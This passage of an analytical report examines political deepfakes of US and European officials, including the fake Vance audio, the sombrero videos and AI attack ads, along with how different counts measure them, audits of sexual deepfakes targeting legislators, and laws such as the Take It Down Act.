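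Heavier penalties would make little difference to a case like Rubio's as long as investigators can't identify the impostor. Any of the bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

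## Faked clips of Vance, Ocasio-Cortez, Klobuchar and Jeffries

Whoever imitated Marco Rubio wrote privately to a handful of powerful people. The other officials behind Trump in Cybernews's top six are JD Vance, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Amy Klobuchar and Hakeem Jeffries. The best-known fakes of them were all public, so it is easier to see who spread them and how the corrections worked, though not always who made them.

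### The "leaked" audio of Vance

On 23 March 2025, a TikTok account called Joseiitalia posted what it presented as a leaked recording of Vance. The voice complains that Elon Musk is making the administration look bad and is "cosplaying" as a great American leader although he comes from South Africa. The caption misspelled Vance as "Vence". Schenk (2025), in *Leaked J.D. Vance Audio With Musk Criticism Is AI*, found no older copy of the clip, but the account may have taken the audio from someone else. Nobody seems to have established who made it or with what software.

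The fake leak was believable because Vance had told NBC News nine days earlier, in mild terms, that Musk sometimes made mistakes. Talbert Swan, a bishop, shared the clip on X as real and commented that "the infighting is in full swing", according to NDTV. The clip passed two million plays on TikTok alone, according to 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake*.

Vance's communications director called the audio "100% fake" the same day. Vance threatened a defamation claim against an X user who had posted it. Neither response is strong evidence that the audio was fake, since Vance would have had good reason to deny a real recording too.

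Detection software mostly indicated that the clip was fake. A voice detector from the company Hiya gave Schenk an authenticity score of 9 out of 100. But *Audio of JD Vance criticizing Elon Musk real?* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, also used Hiya's tool and reported only a 47% chance that AI had generated the clip. A German research institute's detector put the probability of a fake at 81%. A Northwestern University professor ran 20 algorithms for PolitiFact, and all of them indicated a fake, though 13 did so only at a lower probability.

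The forensics company GetReal Labs provided better evidence. Its analysts found the best copy they could, removed the background noise and concluded that the rhythm and intonation didn't match Vance's. They also found the poor sound suspicious, because noise hides traces of synthesis. DW and FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Share Phony ‘Leaked’ Audio of Vance Criticizing Musk* both rely on this analysis, so their verdicts are not independent. DW's reporters listened repeatedly and still couldn't tell whether the voice says "South Africa" or "South America", and the subtitles may have determined which one most listeners heard.

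The voice is therefore very probably not Vance's. The evidence that AI produced it is good but somewhat weaker, because some of the detectors might also have flagged a human mimic with a bad microphone as AI. If a mimic made the clip, it would be a hoax but not a deepfake.

### Two fake speeches about a jeans advertisement

In the summer of 2025, the clothing company American Eagle ran an ad campaign in which the actress Sydney Sweeney played on the words "jeans" and "genes". Some critics thought the wordplay echoed eugenics, while conservatives, including Trump, defended Sweeney. Two faked clips soon showed Democrats in Congress talking at length about the campaign.

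The Instagram account MemeRunnerGPT posted the faked clip of Ocasio-Cortez. It appears to show her in the House, denouncing the campaign as Nazi propaganda and calling Sweeney a "sultry little temptress". The video carried the watermark "parody 100% made with AI", according to Salon's *NewsNation’s Cuomo falls for AOC Sydney Sweeney deepfake* (2025).

On 6 August Chris Cuomo, a presenter on the cable channel NewsNation, shared the fake video of Ocasio-Cortez on X and asked why she was talking about jeans instead of Hamas. "This is a deepfake, dude," she replied. Cuomo deleted the post and admitted on air that evening that he had been wrong. He added that the video "did seem like something she would say", according to The Daily Beast's *Chris Cuomo Gives AOC Bizarre Non-Apology After Falling for Sydney Sweeney Deepfake*. He had also conceded that he hadn't listened to the whole clip.

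The correction took less than a day, and the video became national news, because a famous congresswoman was arguing with a famous presenter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1170* names Cuomo in its title and treats his sharing of a labeled parody as the incident. A press-based count would probably have missed the video if only MemeRunnerGPT's followers had seen it.

Klobuchar's case went more slowly. On 30 July she and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led a hearing on data privacy. Someone altered footage of the hearing to show Klobuchar giving a vulgar speech, in which she complains that Democrats are "too fat to wear jeans or too ugly to go outside". Lead Stories (2025) found that one YouTube user had captioned a copy "BREAKING!!!". Another copy drew more than a million views on X. Nobody appears to have identified the maker.

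Klobuchar described what happened next in a New York Times essay on 20 August, three weeks after the hearing. The Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar Op-Ed in The New York Times* reprints much of it. She wanted the video removed or at least labeled. TikTok removed it and Meta labeled it. X did neither, although its rules prohibit inauthentic content that may deceive people. X suggested she try to get a Community Note, a correction that its users write, but wouldn't help her add one.

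She wrote that some viewers clearly believed the video, and she cited research that such fakes leave a lasting bad impression even on people who know they are fake. She also said that the deepfake of her was far from the worst kind, and gave as examples the Rubio impostor and a Maryland school principal whose employer suspended him over a recording that used a clone of his voice to make racist remarks.

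### The sombrero videos

On 29 September 2025, Trump met the Democratic leaders at the White House to discuss a looming government shutdown. Hours later, a video of two of them appeared on Trump's X and Truth Social accounts, Maher reported in *Trump posts racist, AI-generated video of Schumer and Jeffries*. Jeffries stands silently in a sombrero and a false mustache. Beside him, Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, says in a fake voice that nobody likes Democrats anymore and that free health care might win them the votes of "illegal aliens".

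The sombrero joke had started with pro-Trump accounts, according to *What the shutdown meme war says about both parties* (Weigel, 2025), but it isn't clear who made this video. It reached 23 million views on X, according to SAN's *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats*. Tuquero found that users had shared it more than any other AI post on Trump's Truth Social account since his return to office.

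Hardly anyone could have thought the hat was real. The script was more likely to mislead, because it repeated a false claim about what the Democrats wanted. They were asking Congress to extend health insurance subsidies, and undocumented immigrants don't qualify for the federal programs in dispute. Proving that the picture is fake doesn't correct the false claim in the script.

Jeffries called the video racist and told Trump to "say it to my face". Juan Proaño, head of the League of United Latin American Citizens, objected to the costume itself, which cartoonists have long used to portray Mexicans as lazy. Vance found the videos funny, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said this one wasn't his style, according to Axios' *Why Trump and Republicans keep sharing videos of Democrats in sombreros* (2025).

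Trump answered the next day with a second video. It starts with a real interview in which Jeffries condemns the first one, then adds the hat again and a mariachi band whose members all have Trump's face (Dobkin, 2025, *Trump posts another vulgar and racist AI video mocking Jeffries*). On 1 October the White House played both videos on a loop in its press briefing room, according to a pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2025).

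Trump, who appears in more deepfakes than any other official by Cybernews's count, also distributes fakes of his opponents, and few hoaxers have an audience as large as his. About a third of the AI posts that PolitiFact had found by October 2025 degraded other people. The video with the band, which Trump shared, imitates his own face as well as Jeffries's.

The sombrero clips are also an example of how much the counts depend on whom a database lists. The maker faked only Schumer's voice, but Cybernews's top six includes Jeffries and not Schumer. Senator Ted Cruz then posted a video of all 44 Senate Democrats who had voted against the Republican funding bill, each in a sombrero. If Resemble AI had listed all 44 as targets, Cybernews would have found far more than 23 officials with an incident.

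Jeffries soon replied with his own doctored picture, which gave Vance a bloated face and a mullet, according to Roll Call (2025). Vance has laughed at pictures like this, and conservatives have made more of them. Some of his 12 incidents may be such jokes, which do him much less harm than the Musk audio could have.

### The advertisement against Thomas Massie

In 2026, campaigns began paying to show such fakes to voters. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a Republican who often opposed Trump, faced a primary on 19 May against Ed Gallrein, whom Trump had endorsed. MAGA KY, a political committee that Trump's allies ran independently of Gallrein's campaign, made an advertisement in the style of a tabloid exposé. It shows Massie dining and holding hands with Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ilhan Omar, then checking into a hotel with them. WUKY's *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and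 defamatory'* (2026) quotes the narrator as saying, "Thomas Massie, caught in a throuple."

The ad has a notice in white letters at the bottom of the screen that AI was used to create "this satirical ad". The affair was a metaphor for voting with Democrats, but the pictures included imitation security camera footage. Massie said older voters who had never heard of AI would think he had really gone on a date. His own allies at Kentucky 4th PAC also ran a fake, which showed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL, running away from a battlefield while Trump shoots at the enemy. That ad had no apparent AI notice, according to WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

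Massie lost by 10 points. In Gerbo (2026), a Washington Times reporter observed that Gallrein did especially well with older voters, but thought it debatable whether the advertisement had anything to do with that. Too much else was going on in the race to determine the advertisement's effect. It was the most expensive House primary ever, and by a week before the vote Gallrein's side had spent $14.3 million on advertising to Massie's $10.7 million, according to Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026).

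Three serving members of Congress appear in the throuple advertisement, though its makers wanted to hurt only Massie. Republican groups often used AI to put an opponent next to Ocasio-Cortez or Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Each advertisement that shows Ocasio-Cortez can add to her total, even in a state where she isn't running. Cybernews's rules would exclude Massie from any new count once he leaves office in January 2027.

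Other advertisements also showed sitting Republicans, though the April count had found very few of them. In the Texas Senate primary, Ken Paxton's campaign showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic representative Jasmine Crockett. In Tennessee, where Blackburn was running for governor, a Virginia group spent nearly $500,000 to air an AI image of her with a jingle about bribery. Her campaign said Comcast and another cable company removed the ad (Axios, *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad*, 2026).

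#### Spending and disclosure

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running list of ads that used AI. The table's figures from before October come from the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The last figure comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

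| Published or counted up to | Advertisements | Spending | Share without an AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |
| 12 November | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

The project had found less than $50,000 in spending for the 2024 campaigns. In October, Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the advertisements and 88% of the spending. Deck puts their share of the advertisements in November at 90%, a big jump in a month, so that figure may refer to spending.

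The totals include any advertisement made partly with AI, even if the AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so they cover more than deepfakes. The spending figures are what sponsors paid to show the advertisements. Making one can now cost as little as $50, according to an advertising executive Gerbo cites.

The project's staff find advertisements through news reports, their own viewing and searches for AI notices. Those searches find only advertisements that disclose their use of AI, so the true share without a notice is probably higher than 70%. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the project's directors, blame the patchwork of state laws. No federal law requires a notice.

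Deepfakes of ordinary members of Congress can also be missing from every list. Tim Burchett, a Republican representative from Tennessee, said his staff had shown him several harmless deepfakes of himself, according to NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*. Cybernews probably missed most of them.

### Labels, removal and bans

A label is the mildest remedy, because the fake stays up and viewers learn what it is. Kentucky's legislature chose this approach in 2025. A candidate imitated in an advertisement can ask a court to stop the ad unless it has a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure. The law covers the 45 days before an election, according to the legal information site Recording Law. It also encourages courts to rule quickly, according to the text in FindLaw's *Kentucky Revised Statutes Title X. Elections § 117.322*.

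Under these rules, Gallrein had a stronger case than Massie because the clip of Massie included a notice. Massie could have argued only that the notice's white letters were too easy to miss; he could not have objected to the hotel scene itself.

Political consultants have objected to laws like this. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS that responsible campaigns label their material and "bad and nefarious actors" don't. Some states also require a notice saying "manipulated" even when the AI misrepresents nobody, and no one knows how the notices affect viewers. Sweet's first point supports enforcement at least as well, since voluntary labeling has left most AI ads without a notice. Her doubt about the effect on viewers is harder to answer, since Cuomo overlooked a watermark on an implausible speech.

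Klobuchar sponsors the NO FAKES Act with Blackburn and two other senators. The bill would let anyone demand that a platform take down a deepfake of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for speech that the First Amendment protects.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the video of Klobuchar was protected satire. Cato argues that if she thinks her bill would remove it, the bill's exceptions must offer little protection. It also cites the Stanford legal expert Daphne Keller, who calls the bill "seriously bad" for free expression. Cato warns that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid liability and would have to unmask anonymous users. It would rather rely on existing laws against fraud and election interference, and wants politicians to be less easily offended.

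The objection about platforms is strong, because a company that risks a penalty for leaving a video up and none for deleting it will usually delete it. Cato is less convincing on satire. It compares the video to Saturday Night Live, whose viewers know they are watching a comedy show. But the YouTube user who shared the video with a "BREAKING!!!" caption presented it as news. A label would have addressed that problem without removing the joke, and Klobuchar had said she would accept one. Existing law also has gaps, because she could hardly sue a maker nobody had identified.

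Bans are the most far-reaching option, and Klobuchar has called for one on deepfakes of political candidates. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would make it illegal to knowingly use AI audio or video of a federal candidate to trick voters or raise money, but neither chamber's committee had acted on it by May 2026, according to Gerbo. Supporters can argue that a fake released the night before an election leaves no time for a correction. Opponents ask who would decide what counts as deceptive, since the officials who write and enforce the rules are often the ones in the videos.

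California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, prohibited deceptive AI media in election advertising. Newsom had been angry about a parody in which a cloned Kamala Harris calls herself the "ultimate diversity hire". Courts stopped the law on First Amendment grounds, according to Cato. Cato also cites a Florida case, but it concerned the state's threats to television stations over abortion advertisements and involved no deepfakes.

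Other state laws have had mixed results in court, NOTUS reports, and 26 states had such a law in force in 2025. The laws differ enough that a ruling against one state's ban needn't affect another state's labeling requirement. WashU Law's *Political Media* lists a disclosure law in Colorado and separate laws on disclaimers and deepfakes in Michigan. Courts have struck down some of the broader laws, according to Recording Law. Labeling laws should be easier to defend because they let the speech circulate, though satirists may still object to having to label their jokes.

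## What other ways of counting find

Cybernews could find only deepfakes that someone had already written about. Other organizations have counted requests to a video generator, reports of fraud, and names on sexual deepfake sites. Trump comes first in their rankings of celebrities too, but nearly all the legislators that researchers have found on sexual deepfake sites are women.

### Requests, fraud reports and election fakes

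In 2024 Kapwing, an online video company, used a method that didn't depend on the press. It listed more than 500 people famous in American culture, including politicians, athletes and TikTok creators. It then looked at a channel on the chat service Discord where people asked Pika AI, a text-to-video tool, to make clips. Kapwing counted the requests that included each name, according to Voronoi's *The Most Deepfaked Public Figures of 2024* (2024). Trump was named in 12,384 requests, Elon Musk in more than 9,500, Mark Zuckerberg in 1,738 and Bill Gates in 526.

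TechInformed (2024) reports Trump's total as 12,384 "deepfake videos", but the number counts requests made by users of one tool, not published videos. Someone who dislikes the first result may ask ten more times, and a request with Trump's name in it can produce a cartoon that looks nothing like him.

Kapwing counted user requests, which a press-based count can't measure, so its result is good evidence that Trump's first place isn't due only to which fakes reporters choose to cover. But his lead was much smaller. He had at most 30% more requests than Musk, while Cybernews counted almost seven times as many incidents for him as for Rubio. (Musk held none of the 602 offices that Cybernews covered.) Kapwing's results came out a month before the 2024 election, when Trump was a candidate and Musk his most famous supporter, so users may have asked for the people they saw in the news. Kapwing sells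 video tools and gains attention from a ranking of celebrities, but it had no obvious reason to prefer one name to another.

BrokerChooser, a website that compares online brokers, ranks the celebrities whose likenesses appear in reports of AI fraud. News stories give Trump's share as either 12.01% or 19.58% because BrokerChooser published two editions. ITEdgeNews reported the lower figure from an edition that covered "2025 so far". *Donald Trump tops list of most 'Deepfaked Celebrities'* (Batey, 2026) described the edition with the higher figure in June 2026, when data for all of 2025 were available.

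Neither article gives the number of cases behind its percentages, but readers can work it out. All the celebrity shares published from the earlier edition fit a total of 408 cases, and all those from the later one fit 429. So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

| Celebrity | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 12.01% (49 cases) | 19.58% (84 cases) |
| Elon Musk | 3.92% (16) | 10.49% (45) |
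| Taylor Swift | 4.41% (18) | 3.03% (13) |
| Will Smith | 5.39% (22) | At most 3.26% (14) |
| Total | 408 | 429 |

Trump and Musk together gained 64 cases while the total grew by only 21, so the combined count for everyone else must have fallen by 43. Swift's count fell by five and Smith's by at least eight. Adding months can't lower a count of past cases, so BrokerChooser must also have changed its source, its definition of a case or the way it merges duplicates. The two percentages therefore don't show that scammers turned to Trump in late 2025.

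Batey writes that BrokerChooser examined more than 4,000 AI fraud incidents and that Trump accounts for 19.58% of "all incidents analysed", which would be about 800 cases. The true number is almost certainly 84, or 19.58% of 429 cases, which are presumably the ones that involved a celebrity.

"Fraud" is also a loose description of them. In the earlier edition, the actor James Earl Jones tied with Swift for third place. Jones had agreed to let AI recreate his voice as Darth Vader, and his cases seem to come from a controversy about the character's use in the video game Fortnite, in which nobody was cheated. Neither ITEdgeNews nor Batey names the "fraud incident logs" that BrokerChooser used, but the inclusion of this dispute suggests that they contain news stories rather than victims' complaints. If so, the ranking has the same bias toward famous people as Cybernews's. BrokerChooser also has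 a commercial interest in the subject, since people who fear fake investment ads may look for help choosing a broker.

Surfshark counted election deepfakes by country instead of ranking people. It is a sister company of Cybernews, so its count isn't an independent check. Surfshark found 235 incidents in 46 countries from 2020 through September 2026, all "reported by news media" (Gibson, 2026, *Surge in election-related deepfakes*). The United States had 87, India 19 and the United Kingdom 10.

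India has about four times as many people as the United States but less than a quarter as many incidents. American campaigns may really produce more fakes. But researchers who read mostly English-language news would also find more of the American ones, and could easily miss incidents in India's many other languages.

Surfshark gives figures for separate years, which the Cybernews total lacks. It found 28 American incidents in 2024 and 34 in the first nine months of 2026, a rise of 21% even before the midterm elections. But the difference is only six incidents, and reporters were probably looking harder for AI in campaigns by 2026. Surfshark's 87 American incidents over almost seven years are far fewer than Cybernews's 156 over two, presumably because most fakes of officials, such as a picture of Trump as pope, have little to do with an election.

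### Sexual deepfakes of members of Congress

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual pictures or videos of a person, real or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank that studies disinformation, published the first count of AI-made imagery of this kind showing members of Congress.

The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports 35,239 mentions of 26 members of Congress, 25 women and one man, on 11 well-known sites. The project's researchers found the sites by searching Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn" and "deepfake congress". They then built a search engine that covered only those sites and entered every member's name, along with abbreviations and nicknames.

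The group found depictions of nearly one in six women in Congress but only one in 386 men. It says women were 70 times more likely to be depicted. The rate for women is a little over 60 times the rate for men, so the 70 is probably an odds ratio, which is somewhat higher. Party and home state made no difference, and older members were slightly less likely to be depicted.

Cybernews found about seven members of the House with an incident of any kind. The two results differ in almost every respect:

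| | Cybernews | American Sunlight Project |
|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | A database of cases in the news | 11 sexual deepfake sites |
| Whom they looked for | 602 officials in office in April 2026 | Members of Congress in office in late 2024 |
| Period | About two years from March 2024 | Whatever was online in early November 2024 |
| Unit | Incident | Mention of a name |
| People found | 23, including about 7 House members | 26, from both chambers |
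| Total | 156 | 35,239 |

Some of the 26 left Congress in January 2025, so Cybernews would not have looked for them. The 26 also include senators, but Cybernews found at most 18 members of Congress, even if all 11 senators and governors on its list were senators. A search of 11 sites for one type of fake therefore found more legislators than Cybernews found in two years of news reports about every type.

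The difference in units matters even more for a ranking. With 35,239 mentions shared among 26 people, at least one member must have had more than 1,350, about 15 times Trump's 90 incidents. This doesn't show that the member was deepfaked more than Trump, because the researchers didn't search for Trump, who held no office at the time, and a mention is a much smaller unit than an incident. One video could produce several mentions if the name appears in its title, its tags and a page of search results.

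For the same reason, the 35,239 mentions aren't 35,239 fakes, although the American Sunlight Project's announcement refers to "tens of thousands of pieces" of abuse. USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024) reports that the researchers acknowledged other limits. They recorded how often a name appeared but not the context, and a common name could belong to somebody else. Searching for names in quotation marks reduced false matches but didn't eliminate them. The number of members is more reliable than the number of mentions, because false or repeated matches for someone already on the list don't change it.

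The researchers then told the members' offices about their findings. Within 48 hours, the material on 14 members had disappeared from the sites, so a search two days later would have produced very different results. The researchers couldn't explain the removals and wrote that they "may be coincidental", according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. They added that a woman without the resources of a congressional office would be very unlikely to get such a fast response.

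The group has a stake in the issue, since it was urging Congress to pass bills against these fakes before the session ended and its chief executive, Nina Jankowicz, has been a target. Still, it described its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search.

In November 2026, the activist outlet YAC News gave a much higher number in the headline of *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026). It wrote that 83 congresswomen "are targeted", which would be more than half of the women in Congress. Comparing this figure with the 25 from 2024 requires knowing whether it counts only actual fakes or also pages that invite users to make them, a distinction that turned out to be crucial in Europe.

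### The audits of European parliaments

In September 2026 the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published a much larger search, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026). It looked for deepfakes of 5,872 national parliamentarians in all 27 European Union countries, about 94% of the members of those countries' lower or only chambers. Shultz left out independents and non-binary members because there were too few for statistical analysis.

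From 16 to 20 July, Shultz searched for each name on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or secretly taken pictures of women. The search ran through Google, so the researchers never had to open or store the material. Thirty-six of the sites produced results, for a total of 147 members from 22 countries (138 women and nine men).

To check that the sites don't produce a page for any name, Shultz also searched for 100 names from a name generator. Ninety-three returned nothing, but seven matched because real adult performers use the same names. If 7% of the 5,872 real names had produced such false matches, there would have been about 410, nearly three times the number of members in the final result. Shultz must have removed most such matches, presumably by checking whom each result described.

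#### How the figure of 33 comes about

Shultz reports that women were 33 times more likely than men to appear, but this figure is a ratio of odds. A group's odds are the number of people found divided by the number not found. Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, says the 138 women found were 7.3% of the women members, which means there were about 1,890 women in total. The women's odds were therefore about 138 to 1,750, and the men's were about 9 to 3,970. The ratio is roughly 35.

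Shultz then adjusted for age, political leaning, seniority, national law and whether a member's name suggested a migrant background. The adjusted figure is 33, close to the raw one, so the gap is not due to the women in these parliaments being younger or more prominent. Shultz used a Firth-corrected logistic regression, which is designed for rare outcomes, where an ordinary regression tends to exaggerate effects.

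The count includes only nine men, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. If the search had missed nine others, the true ratio would be about half as high. But eight of the nine appeared only in old search results whose pages no longer showed anything, so a stricter definition would leave hardly any men. The gap is very large however the men are counted.

#### What it means to be "associated with" a deepfake

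Shultz described the 147 members in the audit as "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, though headlines called them all victims or targets. Most of them fall under "associated with". *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the researchers directly found faked pictures or videos in only 38 cases. If each case is a different member, they found a live fake of about one woman in 50, compared with the one in 14 implied by the full count of 147. Fewer than ten of the live pictures may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

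The rest were traces of removed material, requests for fakes, or what Shultz calls gateways. A gateway is a page with a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a "nudifier", an app that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Visitors can make a fake on their own device in a few clicks and leave nothing online to count.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, an October follow-up on the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites for all 720 members and found 50, of whom 46 were women.

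| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual picture that was still online | 8 |
| A gateway page with a link to a nudifier | 22 |
| A page, raw material or a request under the member's name | 11 |
| A search result whose page no longer showed anything | 37 |
| A search result for a site that authorities had shut down | 26 |

The rows add up to more than 50 because some members appear in several. The third and fourth rows don't prove that anyone ever made a fake. Some sites list politicians' names only to attract search traffic, so a result that leads to nothing may never have led to a fake.

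The 46 are about one in six of the women in the European Parliament, the same share that the American Sunlight Project had found in Congress. But the European figure includes gateways and dead links, and the share of women with a picture still online was closer to one in 35, so the match does not show that the two bodies have the same problem.

The audits could also undercount, because they depend on what Google has indexed and miss private chat groups and pictures that circulate without a name. Shultz has written that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

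#### Findings that changed between studies

Shultz is also the lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, and the European audits extend its work on Congress. The three searches therefore share a researcher and a basic technique, so a flaw in the technique would affect them all. But they do not depend on press coverage, and all three found a huge gap between women and men.

Other results have differed between analyses. In a blog post for the European Digital Media Observatory, also called *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz reported preliminary results for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Members were meaningfully less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against sexual deepfakes, and seniority made little difference. In the larger audit, such laws made no visible difference, but women who were ministers or party leaders were much more likely to appear than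 their colleagues.

The studies covered different countries and very different numbers of sites, so either result could be correct for its own sample. A national law is unlikely to have much effect on websites that operate from other countries. Countries with a serious problem may also be the first to pass laws, which would hide any benefit of those laws in a comparison like this.

Agora receives funding from the Mercator Foundation and wants stricter rules for app stores, search engines and web hosts. After the September audit, 119 members of the European Parliament signed a letter calling for tougher enforcement. Agora's aims give it a reason to lead with the 147 rather than the 38, but it also published the breakdown by category for the European Parliament, so readers can apply a narrower definition themselves.

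### Why press-based counts miss this material

Several things keep sexual deepfakes of politicians out of the public articles that Resemble AI relies on.

Researchers and journalists often withhold targets' names. The American Sunlight Project didn't identify the 26 members because naming them would have encouraged people to search for the pictures. This was clearly the right decision, but it means that no database could add the study to any member's total. The AI Incident Database records the whole study as a single incident, *Incident 874*. If Resemble AI does the same, the 35,239 mentions become one entry with no named target, which Cybernews would not have found by searching for officials' names.

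The women may not know that the fakes exist. Jankowicz learned about the fakes of her from a Google alert in 2023. A politician who finds out has to decide whether to complain in public, which would tell many more people that the pictures exist. Trump and Vance, by contrast, have little reason to keep quiet, because calling a recording fake helps them.

Women in politics have also learned to expect indifference. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* quotes a member of parliament who took part in a 2016 study of harassment: "It is the norm. If you react, everyone says, 'So what? Big deal!'" The remark was about abuse in general and predates convincing AI fakes, but someone who expects that response is unlikely to call a reporter about a fake picture.

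Fact-checkers identified many of the fakes of Trump, but they have little to check in sexual deepfakes. They investigate claims that people might believe, such as a video that seems to show the president leaving a hospital. Sexual deepfakes humiliate the women in them whether or not anyone believes they are real, and the sites that publish them often don't claim that they are. One of the largest, CFake, described its contents on its front page as altered photographs of famous people, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

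French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on CFake, showing 14,000 people, among them heads of state and legislators. Resemble AI's whole database had only 2,567 incidents, and sexual images of adults and children together made up 22% of them. Shultz cites a widely used estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those show women. Differences in definition are unlikely to explain so large a gap between the percentages, even though the estimate covers only videos and the database counts incidents.

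A press-based ranking is therefore weakest for the women in Congress, whose totals may leave out the most common kind of fake altogether.

### How the Take It Down Act works

Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, after Melania Trump campaigned for it. Its criminal part applies to people who publish sexual images, and a separate part applies to the platforms that host them.

The criminal part makes it a federal crime to publish a sexually explicit fake of an identifiable adult without consent if the publisher intends or causes harm. The authorities can also seize property used in the crime, including a website's domain name. The law makes an exception for matters of public concern. A defendant who had made a fake of a senator might try to claim this exception by calling the picture political comment, though a fake nude seems unlikely to inform any public question.

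The rules for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform must give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image shared without their consent. It must remove the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. The law firm alert *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026) calls this the first comprehensive federal enforcement scheme for such images on online platforms.

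The FTC began by sending letters. In the week before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. On 20 May the agency warned 12 companies that offer nudifiers that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, according to the FTC (2026). They face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A company could comply with this part of the law by adding a request form, and this part would not stop it from producing fakes.

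In June, the Justice Department seized the domains of CFake and a related site, SOCFake, the first domains seized under the Act. Italian police had alerted the American authorities and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice and accused him of helping to run CFake. The case shows that the law can be used against a site whose operators live abroad if American authorities can redirect its domain and foreign police will help.

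An individual victim still has to find the picture first. She then has to send a request to each platform that hosts it and wait up to two days. If nothing happens, she can report the platform through an online form described in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Most victims don't have staff to do this work, as a congressional office does. A platform has to remove only identical copies, so the victim may have to begin again if someone crops the picture or changes it slightly.

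Shultz and colleagues praise the 48-hour deadline, which European Union law lacks, but object that such laws act only after the harm is done. These laws also have little effect on gateways, since a page with an official portrait and a link contains no intimate image to remove. The EU has also decided to ban nudifier apps from 2 December 2026. The ban's success will depend on enforcement against small companies that are often outside Europe.

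In late September, more than three months after the seized site CFake disappeared, searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from it. The seizure reduces the number of live pictures a search can find, but it may add an entry to a count based on press reports, because it made the news.

The Act also doesn't give victims a right to sue the person who made the fake. The DEFIANCE Act would create that right, and could make people who create, share or receive such images pay damages. The Senate has passed it, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November 2026, YAC News reported.
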